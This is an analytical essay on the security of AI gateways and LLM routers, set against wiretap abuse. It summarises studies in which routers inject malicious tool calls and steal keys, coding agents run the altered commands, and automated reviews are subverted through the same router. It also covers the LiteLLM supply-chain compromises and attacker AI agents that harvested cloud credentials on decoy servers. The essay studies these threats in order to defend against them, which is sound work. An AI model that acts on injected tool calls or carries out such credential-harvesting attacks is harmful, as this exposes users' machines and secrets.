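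To identify the equipment, Citizen Lab bought a second-hand Sandvine PacketLogic device and tested it in a laboratory. It produced redirects in the same format, with the same unusual fixed number in every packet. One detail of the timing differed, which the researchers attributed to the age of the device's software. They found no other product with the same features and thought it unlikely that another company had copied Sandvine's code. They had less evidence about who gave the orders. The operators in Turkey had previously used spyware whose maker claims to sell only to governments, which suggests state involvement but doesn't prove it.

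Sandvine called the findings "false, misleading, and wrong" and demanded the device back. It argued that the product could not insert malicious content and that its licence prohibited such use. But it acknowledged that the device could insert a single packet, which is enough for a redirect. This makes Citizen Lab's explanation more convincing than Sandvine's denial, and the licence evidently did not prevent the misuse. Sandvine cited confidentiality and would not discuss any business in either country.

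In February 2024 the US government restricted exports to Sandvine because customers had used its products for mass censorship and to target activists. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the government lifted the restrictions that October, after Sandvine had replaced its leadership and left 32 non-democratic countries, with 24 more to follow. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms in *Proceed with caution* (2024) but doubted that anyone could yet tell whether they would last.

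Redirection of this kind has continued in Egypt. The Record's *Egyptian opposition politician hacked with Predator spyware, researchers confirm* describes a 2023 case in which Citizen Lab traced the attack to a link between Telecom Egypt and Vodafone Egypt. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that the attack had happened without the Egyptian authorities' knowledge.

### Cases that nobody found

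These abuses came to light only through things such as a confession, an audit log or a scan by outside researchers, so the known cases cannot establish how common abuse is. The NSA's 12 cases would imply about 24 in total if its checks caught half of all intentional misuse, and about 240 if they caught one in twenty. The letter to Grassley doesn't indicate which rate is closer to the truth.

Oversight that relies on self-reporting probably misses many violations. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a separate FBI activity, the low-level inquiries known as assessments. GAO (2026) found that the FBI relied on staff to report their own violations, and the FBI acknowledged that this probably produced an undercount.

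Counts of known violations can also overstate misuse. An employee who runs an improper batch of 19,000 names has made one bad decision, but it can appear in the figures as 19,000 bad searches. An organisation that audits thoroughly will also find more violations than one that barely looks. The FBI's record looks worse than that of many phone companies partly because Justice Department lawyers were checking it.

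Agencies reply that their checks work. In 2013 an NSA official told senators that 12 wilful violations in ten years was "essentially, one per year", and that any large organisation would be proud of the agency's compliance programme. *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, includes these remarks but objects that managers may never have uncovered many other cases. The objection is strong because audits are known to have caught only four of the 12.

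The reply is more convincing for the FBI's recent searches. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the intelligence agencies, puts compliance at 98.9% and notes that the Justice Department reports every violation to the court and to Congress. The lawyers reviewed every labelled search, not just those that prompted a complaint, so the figure is a compliance rate for all labelled searches. An April 2026 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, also found that the reforms were having their intended effect, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026).

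But the rate covers only searches that the FBI recorded and labelled as involving Americans. When the lawyers reviewed 10,667 searches labelled as involving foreigners, they found 64 that were for Americans, most of them run without the required approval. The Inspector General also found that a filtering tool in the FBI's main search system had been generating searches that the FBI did not track, so an audit of the logs could not have found violations among them.

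## Recorded attacks on AI gateways

The public record of attacks on AI gateways is much shorter than the wiretap record, and most of it dates from 2026. Some attackers ran their own routers. Others tampered with the gateway software that honest operators install, or broke into gateways left open to the internet. Most seem to have wanted keys, money or free computing power, and showed little interest in what the agents were doing. The main exceptions are nine routers that altered the responses passing through them.

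### Dishonest routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 third-party routers. They bought access to 28 on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from Shopify-hosted shops. They collected the other 400, all free, from public online communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two routers altered responses only under certain conditions, so a short trial could easily have missed them.

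The researchers also tested whether routers stole the secrets that passed through them. A router can copy a key without changing any message, so comparing what went in with what came out would not reveal the theft. The researchers therefore planted credentials of their own. A planted credential, often called a canary, looks like an ordinary cloud key but triggers an alert when someone tries to use it. Its owner never uses it, so any use means that somebody has copied it. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes canary keys for Amazon's cloud, where the alert identifies which key the thief tried to use.

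Someone used Amazon keys that had passed through 17 of the free routers. One router also drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had planted.

This method produces few false alarms, but it detects only thieves who use what they steal. A router that stored the keys for later, or copied prompts and source code instead, would have gone undetected, so the count of 17 probably understates the amount of copying. The thief in each case is also hard to identify. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a request can pass through several routers before it reaches a model provider. Each router can read the request, but the client normally knows only the first. Some of the 17 routers may have had honest operators who passed the traffic on to a thief.

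### Honest routers with bad suppliers

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments to see how traffic reaches strangers this way. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share access to models. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4 and to run more than seven sessions of OpenAI's Codex. The traffic in at least one session contained several credentials.

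In the second experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured relays, which are simple routers, on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and other people then built them into working routes to model providers. About 2 billion tokens passed through the relays. In this traffic, the researchers found 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 credentials.

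In all 440 sessions, the relay could have run shell commands on the agent's machine. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was running commands without first asking its user. A hostile relay could have sent those agents the hostile version of `lodash` without any user reviewing the command. The researchers controlled these relays, so the experiment shows how much a malicious operator could have reached, not actual damage.

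### How far the router study extends

These results show that some routers alter agents' traffic and that keys sent through some routers get stolen. They are a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere. The sample leans heavily towards places where people look for cheap or free access, where sellers may be anonymous and have no reputation to protect. PayPal's engineers, who run a gateway for their colleagues, and established vendors with signed customer contracts have very different incentives, so the figure of nine routers in 428, about 2%, shouldn't be applied to their gateways.

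The paid sample is also small. Even if Liu and colleagues had drawn the 28 paid routers at random from all those on sale, finding one bad router would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The 2% figure is also a share of routers, so the share of affected traffic would be far lower if the nine had hardly any users, and could be higher if one of them was popular.

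### The March 2026 LiteLLM compromise

An organisation that runs its own gateway avoids dishonest operators but usually still depends on software somebody else wrote. Many organisations use LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant open-source router and reports more than 240 million downloads of its ready-to-run version.

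On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which developers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project's automated build system used. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes they used credentials stolen in that attack to gain publishing access. They uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The source code on GitHub was unaffected, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

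The malicious code searched the machine for secrets, including:

- environment variables, where software often keeps its keys;
- SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to other machines;
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts;
- access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers;
- database passwords.

It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

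PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. According to the security company Halborn, a bug in the malicious code revealed the attack by starting runaway processes until the machine crashed. The intruders in Athens similarly gave themselves away when a faulty update stopped text messages from arriving.

Many gateways were unaffected because they ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package that contains the gateway and everything it needs to run. The image used fixed versions of its components. The people at risk were those who installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without specifying a version. Some of them had not chosen to install it, because other AI tools download LiteLLM automatically as a component.

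The March attack still had consequences in August, when TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* reported that terabytes of data had leaked online in an affair involving more than 2,500 organisations. Security researchers have linked the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP, although Trend Micro discusses difficulties with the attribution. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of the group.

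### Stolen keys and intercepted traffic

The evidence from the March attack supports only theft from the machines that installed the package, though the attack is sometimes described as an interception of AI traffic. LiteLLM says the malicious code collected stored secrets, and does not mention any copying of prompts or changes to tool calls. Help Net Security reports that the code had access to every request and response that the affected systems handled. It could plausibly have had this access, since both compromised versions carried it in the part of LiteLLM that runs the gateway.

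Help Net Security also attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches a malicious package instead of a private one with the same name. LiteLLM's own explanation, that the attackers used stolen publishing access, is more credible because the project could examine its accounts and release records.

An organisation can replace stolen keys, but it can't take back prompts that an attacker has read. If the attacker has altered a tool call, the organisation may have to check everything the agent did afterwards. Key theft can also lead to interception, because a thief with the right cloud credentials might be able to return and take control of the gateway. It is therefore risky to treat the March attack as finished once the malicious package is gone.

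### The October 2026 compromise

In October, attackers pushed a malicious version of LiteLLM through the release process that LiteLLM had rebuilt after March. As part of the rebuild, LiteLLM had isolated its build systems, added stricter security checks and begun to sign its Docker images cryptographically so that users could confirm where an image came from.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the project's account of the attack. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then used that token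 to obtain similar tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, which worked only from a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week the project had relaxed the rule so that it could publish fixes more often, and any engineer could start a release if another approved it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and so could do both. Wang points out that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the rule anyway.

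The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI on 21 October and remained there for about an hour and 45 minutes. This time the official Docker images were also affected, and LiteLLM took nearly another hour to remove them because it had to wake the staff who had access. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's official pipeline had built and signed the malicious version. Customers who checked the signature could therefore confirm that the software came from LiteLLM, but not detect that an attacker controlled the release.

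The malware stole many of the same things as in March. According to KIberblick, it took the model providers' keys from the gateway's own database. Martin reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but automated build systems may download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, but about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense.

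Wang found that the attacker showed the same priority inside LiteLLM's systems, searching for further credentials and concentrating on keys for AI models. Gateways hold many such keys, which is why PayPal's engineers consider their own gateway a high-value target.

### Gateways open to the internet

An attacker doesn't need to compromise a supplier if a gateway is reachable from the internet and poorly protected. Wiz tested 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294, just under 10%, accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). The key gave access to the providers' keys that the gateway held, and in tests it could also lead to the operator's cloud account. Administrators can often change where a gateway sends requests, so an attacker with the key might be able to reroute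 them. The figure covers only gateways exposed to the internet, not those protected inside a company's network.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, Microsoft, August 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials, gave themselves lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes a similar case at one organisation. The hijacked machine was named "LiteLLM-Proxy" and had permission to use Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The intruder used it to mine cryptocurrency, which almost any hijacked computer can do.

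These intruders may not have realised what they had found, or may not have cared. Someone more interested in the victim could have used the same access to read prompts. The reports contain no sign that anyone did, but copying prompts is harder to notice than mining cryptocurrency, which uses so much computing power that an operator is likely to spot it.

### What decoy servers recorded

Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that MadPot, the company's worldwide network of decoy servers, captured requests from attackers' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The attackers ran the agents on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing whether a system can be broken into. The requests included the agents' working memory from hacking campaigns. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* adds that the attackers wanted the keys held by LiteLLM gateways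 and by Dify, a tool for building AI applications.

The attackers' agents had sent their notes to a server controlled by a stranger, who read them. Ordinary users of cheap routers also make this mistake.

In December, Amazon reported on a decoy that posed as an MCP tool server. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) relays the details. An AI agent asked the decoy for its list of tools and took 348 milliseconds to pick out the one that returned cloud credentials. It had tested them within ten seconds, and it carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes with almost no human help. An attack this fast could be over before staff had reviewed the alert and quarantined the agent.

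Decoys show what attackers try, but not how often the attempts succeed against a properly defended gateway. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM and two programs for running models. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. But roughly three quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by listing the available models, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Lenhard's company uses the data in its fraud-detection product, so it has some interest in the threat looking large, though these last two figures make it look smaller.

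### Altered responses in four coding agents

The router study measured what routers did but did not test whether an agent would act on an altered response. Fu and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, using a router they controlled and assuming the model provider was honest.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 in each of four categories: running hostile code, writing faulty code, leaking private data and installing compromised software. They then gave four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) three real software-repair tasks and had the router insert one malicious call into each run. Pairing every call with every task gave 1,200 runs per set-up. They repeated the test at four levels of subtlety, from crude to hard to spot. They also recorded the model's normal responses beforehand and replayed them, so that any difference would come from the router and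 not from the model's natural variation.

Without added protection, the agents stopped none of the malicious tool calls at any level. Fu and colleagues say most users let agents run every action without asking, and they used that setting in the main test, so the agents had little opportunity to refuse.

Fu and colleagues also tested more cautious settings, namely Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to only read files, and settings in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor that automatically review risky actions. None of these settings stopped the attacks either. Planning mode only instructs the model, so it has no effect on a tool call that the model did not write. The automated reviews send their questions through the same router, so whoever controls the router can tamper with them.

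The study measured automated behaviour, so it left out Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves actions one by one. The result therefore doesn't show that a careful user would miss every malicious command. It does suggest that the agent's work would give such a user little warning, since checking only whether the bug was fixed would usually reveal nothing wrong. In a test of the crudest alterations with four models, the agent's task completion rate fell by about one percentage point with two models and about seven with the other two.

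### Results for client-side defences

Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code that check tool calls before the client runs them. The first is an allowlist, which makes the client refuse any command that names an unapproved web domain or software package. The second is a separate language model that reviews each risky action in light of the task. This model connected directly to its own provider, so the router could not interfere with it.

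| Defence | Malicious tool calls stopped | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The ranges cover the four levels of subtlety. All four reviewers did best against the crudest alterations, and Qwen3.6-Plus did best against the subtler ones. The last column gives the proportion of interruptions that were mistakes, not the chance that a harmless action gets blocked. This proportion helps a developer decide whether to take the next warning seriously. At the worst level for Kimi-2.7 Code, more than half of the interruptions were mistakes.

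The allowlist scored low partly because the test covered a range of attacks. It can catch a swapped package, as in the `lodash` example, but it has nothing to check when the malicious call writes a subtle bug into a file, and a quarter of the samples were faulty code. An allowlist is probably a better defence against swapped packages than its overall score suggests.

Claude Code never sent the reviewer models edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so even a perfect reviewer could have stopped at most about 88% of the calls. This gap looks fairly easy to fix. A more capable reviewer might also do better, since Fu and colleagues used only DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models in this role.

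Stopping 64% of malicious calls is useful, but it is less reassuring against a router than against a one-off attack, because the router handles every response and can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a router that tried three times would get at least one call past the best reviewer about 73% of the time. But each blocked attempt also gives the user a reason to suspect the router and switch to another.

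These figures are much lower than the perfect score for Aegis, but the two studies used different attacks and designs, so they don't show which system is better. Fu and colleagues caution that their rates are specific to their set-up, which used three tasks, hand-written attacks and one run for each combination.

Liu and colleagues tested three of their own defences against a research router that carried out the attacks from their study on four public agent frameworks. The defences were a policy gate that refuses any tool call the rules don't permit, a screen that checks responses for anything unusual, and a log to which the client can only add entries, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what arrived. According to Help Net Security's summary, blocking high-risk commands can stop obvious attacks, and screening can flag odd tool calls before they run. The log doesn't prevent attacks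 by itself, but it could help a victim work out which commands to undo.

All of these defences check whether a tool call looks dangerous, but none can verify that the model wrote it. They can therefore miss a malicious call that looks ordinary or block a genuine one that looks strange. Fu and colleagues conclude that model providers would have to supply the missing check, for example by signing their responses.

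## How far the wiretap comparison applies to AI gateways

Intruders have taken control of both wiretap systems and AI gateways, but that alone doesn't show the two carry similar risks. Security researchers supplied most of the argument for the comparison in two earlier disputes about encryption.

In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a master key that would let officials decrypt messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, examined the dangers of this kind of scheme. Most of the same researchers met again after the FBI director and the British prime minister renewed the demand for access. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, concluded that the damage would now be even greater. Applied to AI gateways, their reasoning runs as follows:

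1. A system that gives access to many people's data in one place attracts attackers.
2. Nobody can reliably reserve a built-in means of access for its authorised users.
3. Misuse of this access is hard to detect.
4. AI gateways have all of these features.
5. Building AI gateways therefore creates a risk comparable to that of building wiretaps.

The two papers support the claims about attackers, authorised users and detection. Both predate AI agents, so the last two steps need separate support.

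### Valuable targets and strong defences

The 1997 paper warned that stealing a few keys from a central store could unlock much of what a company had encrypted, which would make the store worth an expensive attack. The 2015 paper cited the US government's personnel office, whose poor security had exposed sensitive data from many agencies at once.

But a company can also defend one valuable gateway more carefully than a thousand laptops, because it can put its best engineers in charge of it. Abelson and colleagues argue that the need for quick access rules out some of the best defences. The owner of an extremely valuable key would normally keep it offline or split it among several people, which is impractical if the police need data at short notice. A gateway is even harder to protect in this way because it uses its keys on every request.

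Some evidence comes from other equipment that companies install at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and the devices that let staff connect from home. In Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, as reported by SecurityWeek, this equipment made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited software flaws, up from 3% a year earlier. Companies fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in it during the year. In Verizon's 2026 study, network devices accounted for 5% of breaches, up from 1.5%, according to Eclypsium (2026), a security company that promotes its guidance on protecting such devices. Part of that rise comes from a change in how Verizon classifies cases.

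Attackers target equipment that companies bought for protection. However, these devices are often exposed to the internet, which may attract attackers as much as the access the devices provide. A gateway that can be reached only from a company's own network should be a less tempting target.

### Access for authorised users only

The claim that nobody can reserve access for authorised users is too strong if it means access controls always fail. Banks let some staff move large sums of money, and most of those staff don't steal it. As FBI director, James Comey argued that designing interception into a system from the start, with clear legal rules, made more sense than patching it in later.

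Abelson and colleagues claim, more modestly, that guaranteed access for the police creates a serious risk that criminals will gain the same access. They report that the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch with mandated wiretap functions that it was given to test. In 2010 an IBM researcher also found weaknesses in Cisco's published design for internet wiretaps, after several European carriers had installed insecure versions. Both systems had the planned "front door" that Comey wanted. The Clipper Chip had flaws too, even though the NSA had designed it.

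Some of their other evidence is weaker. They write that insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, but the better-documented abuses there involved call records.

The risk depends heavily on how many people can request access. The 1997 paper counted more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. Under the rules of the time, a keyholder would have had two hours, day or night, to confirm that a request was genuine and respond. Inside a company, a supervisor usually knows who is entitled to a key. The 2015 paper acknowledges that companies already keep spare keys for their own data and that this works "tolerably well", but says it probably would not work across many countries and legal systems.

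This makes the argument much stronger for a large gateway vendor, with thousands of customers and legal demands from several countries, than for a company's own gateway with a few administrators. A small team can still be careless, as happened with the gateways that accepted an example administrator key.

### Detecting misuse

Government access has to be kept secret from the person under investigation. According to the 1997 paper, this removes "the first line of defense" against misuse, the vigilance of the key's owner. Secrecy also makes the system harder to test.

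A company that runs an AI gateway has much less reason for secrecy than a wiretap operator. It can tell staff that the gateway exists, log what administrators do and invite outsiders to test it. These measures can make misuse easier to detect, but staff who know about the gateway may still not know what someone has done with it. If an administrator copies a developer's prompts, the developer sees nothing unusual.

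Altering a message is, in principle, easier to detect than just reading it. If a gateway swaps `lodash` for a hostile package, the provider may have a record of the original command, while the developer's machine has the altered one. Comparing the two would reveal the change, but the records belong to different companies and normally nobody compares them.

### Chosen gateways and mandated taps

The law requires American carriers to have wiretap capability, while many organisations choose to install a gateway. The 1997 paper treats a similar difference as fundamental. It found almost no overlap between what governments and businesses wanted from spare encryption keys. A business might need to recover an old file after an employee left, but it would hardly ever need the key to a past phone call. It could also recover the file openly, during working hours. Governments wanted secret access to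 live communications at any hour.

An AI gateway falls somewhere between the two. It serves its owner's purposes, and the owner knows it is there. But it also handles live traffic at all hours, and according to the 1997 paper, businesses had little reason to let a third party read such traffic.

The people whose data passes through a gateway often did not choose it. A company's managers choose the gateway, and its developers may have to accept that choice to keep their jobs. A customer who writes to the company's support agent may not know the gateway exists.

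Whether a company chose to install a gateway or the government required it mainly affects whether the access is legitimate. It makes less difference to keeping out intruders, because a stolen administrator key works equally well on either kind.

Organisations can also switch away from a gateway they distrust, often by editing one address. American phone customers can't avoid wiretaps by changing carrier, since every carrier must support them. The threat of losing customers gives gateway vendors a reason to behave well.

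Switching gateways may be harder than editing the address, because the new gateway has to do everything else the old one did, such as managing keys and handling outages. Switching helps only if the customer has noticed a problem, and the new gateway might run the same software as the old one.

The biggest difference between a gateway and a wiretap is that someone who captures a gateway can change what an agent does, rather than only copy a conversation. This makes gateways more dangerous. "Keys Under Doormats" (Abelson et al., 2015) raised a version of this concern about modern encryption, where a third party that holds the key can often forge messages as well as read them. The risk is greater with agents because a forged tool call may run immediately, whereas a forged message to a person still has to persuade them.

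How much worse this is depends on the agent. If it only answers questions about a company's holiday policy, an altered response might mislead a few people. With a coding agent, the attacker might be able to take over the machine.

### Corporate inspection of web traffic

Many companies already decrypt their employees' web traffic to look for malware and leaks, which is a closer precedent for AI gateways than wiretapping. An administrator installs the company's own certificate on each work computer. When an employee visits a website, an inspection device poses as that site, decrypts the traffic, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The browser gives no warning because it trusts the company's certificate. Like an AI gateway, the device handles everything in plain text.

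In *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*, de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot (2020) identified 19 uses for which readable traffic is still relevant, including detecting malware and stopping data leaks. But they warned that the common methods give the intercepting device full access with little oversight, and asked whether these uses justify interception or whether it is just the easiest way to continue old practices. The same question applies to AI gateways. A company that only wants to control spending, for example, may not need to keep its developers' prompts.

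*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how inspection affected the security of connections. Each browser sets up encryption in a characteristic way, so a website can detect interception when software identifies itself as Firefox but sets up encryption differently. The researchers checked 7.75 billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and the Cloudflare network. They estimated that inspection devices, antivirus programs and other software were intercepting 5–10% of connections.

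They also tested 12 corporate inspection devices. With default settings, 11 made connections less secure, and five had severe flaws, such as failing to check websites' certificates properly. In real traffic to shopping sites, 62% of the intercepted connections that showed signs of a network device had become less secure, and only 0.9% had become more secure. An attacker on the network could have broken into 58% of these intercepted connections.

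In the Cloudflare sample, which included antivirus programs, 14% of intercepted connections became more secure, largely because the intercepting software used better encryption than some people's outdated browsers.

*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) tested 13 devices in 2017 and 2018 and found many of the same problems. By default, four did not check certificates at all. Three came with a preset secret key instead of generating a new one for each customer. An attacker could install a copy of the product, extract the key and use it to impersonate any website to staff at other companies using the product.

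Users couldn't see these weaknesses. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explains that an employee's computer may have a strongly encrypted connection to the inspection device while the device has a weak one to the website. Later research mostly agrees. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) reports an overwhelming consensus that interception significantly weakens security, and *mdTLS* (2023) describes it as ironic that devices installed to protect data have become targets. But careful interception seems possible. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) describes a proxy that runs on the user's own computer, with modern encryption and proper certificate checks, as Durumeric and colleagues had recommended.

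The percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to AI gateways. An inspection device has to validate the certificate of any website an employee might visit, whereas a gateway connects to a short list of known providers, which is much easier to get right. The studies also measured weaknesses, not break-ins. Because Durumeric and colleagues did not count the malware that the devices stopped, their results can't show whether the devices made the companies safer overall.

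The precedent is still worrying because many of these products had basic flaws, even though companies chose them, often for security. Being free to choose and switch doesn't help much if buyers can't tell a good product from a bad one. Outside researchers could at least buy the devices, test them and publish the results, which is much harder with a secret wiretap system.

### One gateway or a thousand keys

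Whether a gateway increases the overall risk also depends on what it replaces. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each with its own credentials and a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. The company should expect to lose 20 agents a year. Now suppose it puts them all behind one gateway that has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. The expected loss falls to 10 agents a year, but the company would lose all 1,000 at once in about one year out of 100 and none in the rest.

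The gateway is the better choice if losing 1,000 agents is exactly 1,000 times as bad as losing one, but the harm may grow faster than that. An attacker who controls a few agents might slip a flaw into some code, but other agents might catch it. An attacker who controls all of them can also tamper with the checks, and the company has no clean agents left to help it recover.

In a simple model, harm grows with the square of the number of agents lost, so losing ten is 100 times as bad as losing one. If separate credentials are compromised independently, their expected harm is the square of the mean number lost plus the variance, which is 20² + (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 420. The gateway's expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000. That is about 24 times as high, even though the gateway loses half as many agents on average. To match the separate credentials, its yearly chance of compromise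 would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04%.

Squaring the number lost is a strong assumption, but a much weaker one gives the same result. With these numbers, the gateway becomes the worse choice once harm grows faster than roughly the 1.2th power of the number lost. Some harms probably grow more slowly. For example, a thief who wants to run models at someone else's expense may not be able to use 1,000 accounts, and a company with a gateway can replace the stolen provider keys in one place.

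The figure of 420 also depends on the agents failing independently, which is unlikely if they run the same software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes research showing that one malicious entry in a shared plugin registry can spread to every agent that installs plugins from it automatically. If half of each agent's 2% risk came from a package that all 1,000 agents use, the company would still lose 20 agents a year on average, but there would be a 1% chance of losing all of them at once. The squared figure would rise to about 10,100, slightly worse than the gateway's. Even if the shared package had only a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the squared figure would be about 1,400, more than three times the original 420.

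The figures overstate the gateway's benefit in one respect, because they assume it removes every other risk to the agents. Someone could still break into a developer's laptop. If the gateway prevented only half of the separate compromises, the expected loss would return to about 20. The gateway also can't protect agents that bypass it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 67% of users were reaching AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts.

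But a gateway might stop an attack that would otherwise hit every agent, for example by holding back a malicious update to a tool. In the last two rows of the table, the gateway is assumed to prevent three quarters of the risks to the agents, including the risk from the shared package.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing all 1,000 agents | Average number lost | Average of the squared number |
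|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials, independent risks | Practically zero | 20 | 420 |
| Gateway with a 1% risk, no other risks | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Separate credentials, half the risk from a shared package | 1% | 20 | 10,100 |
| Protective gateway with a 1% risk of its own | 1.25% | 15 | 12,500 |
| Protective gateway with a 0.2% risk of its own | 0.45% | 7 | 4,500 |

When harm grows with the square of the amount lost, almost all of the expected harm comes from the chance of losing everything at once. A gateway is then worth having only if it removes more of that chance than it adds. In the table, the protective gateway cuts the risk from the shared package by 0.75 percentage points, which justifies a gateway with a 0.2% risk of its own but not one with a 1% risk.

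The percentages are only illustrative, and a company would struggle to estimate its own. It could still reduce the damage by using several gateways. If ten gateways each served 100 agents and each had an independent 1% risk, the company would still lose 10 agents a year on average, but the squared figure would fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. Even if spreading security staff across ten gateways doubled the risk to each, the figure would be only about 2,400. The gateways would need separate administrator keys, and preferably different software, because a malicious release of software that all ten shared could still compromise every agent.

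## Access controls and audit records

A company that decides a gateway is worth the risk still has to limit what its administrators, and anyone who steals their keys, can do with it. Phone carriers and intelligence agencies have used most of the available controls for years, and their failures help show what each control can and can't stop.

### Switching the capability off

Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, testified about Salt Typhoon to a US House subcommittee on 2 April 2025. He recommended two changes to CALEA, in a passage that Muffett quotes in *Matt Blaze*. The first would require rigorous security testing, repeated over time and whenever carriers introduce new services or equipment. The second would require wiretap capabilities to be off by default, instead of enabled even in facilities where no wiretap is active. Blaze described an interface in every switch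 as "effectively an open invitation to foreign adversaries".

According to The Washington Times (2025), he also told lawmakers that CALEA had made the Salt Typhoon hack possible. That claim goes further than the public evidence, but his recommendations don't depend on it. The hackers did reach wiretap systems, and they might have found less to use if those systems had been turned off.

Leaving the interception code out is safer than disabling it by default. A disabled setting stops a curious employee, but not someone who can change the software and enable it. In Athens, the intruders bypassed the ordinary controls and started the copying software directly. If the code is absent, an intruder has to write it, although the carrier would need longer to respond to a genuine order. Muffett likes most of the testimony but thinks Blaze leaves "too much wiggle room and risk" by treating off-by-default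 telephone taps alongside encrypted messaging.

An AI gateway has to read the messages that pass through it, but its operator can turn off the storage of full prompts and the rewriting of tool calls, or choose software that does neither. A company that only wants a spending limit doesn't need either function. PayPal's gateway has to alter messages to translate them, so PayPal would have to rely on other controls.

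### Limits on each use

A gateway's operator could limit its staff's access to a particular target and a fixed period, as a wiretap order limits an agency's. An engineer investigating a fault might get permission to read one developer's stored prompts until the end of the day, when the software would automatically withdraw access.

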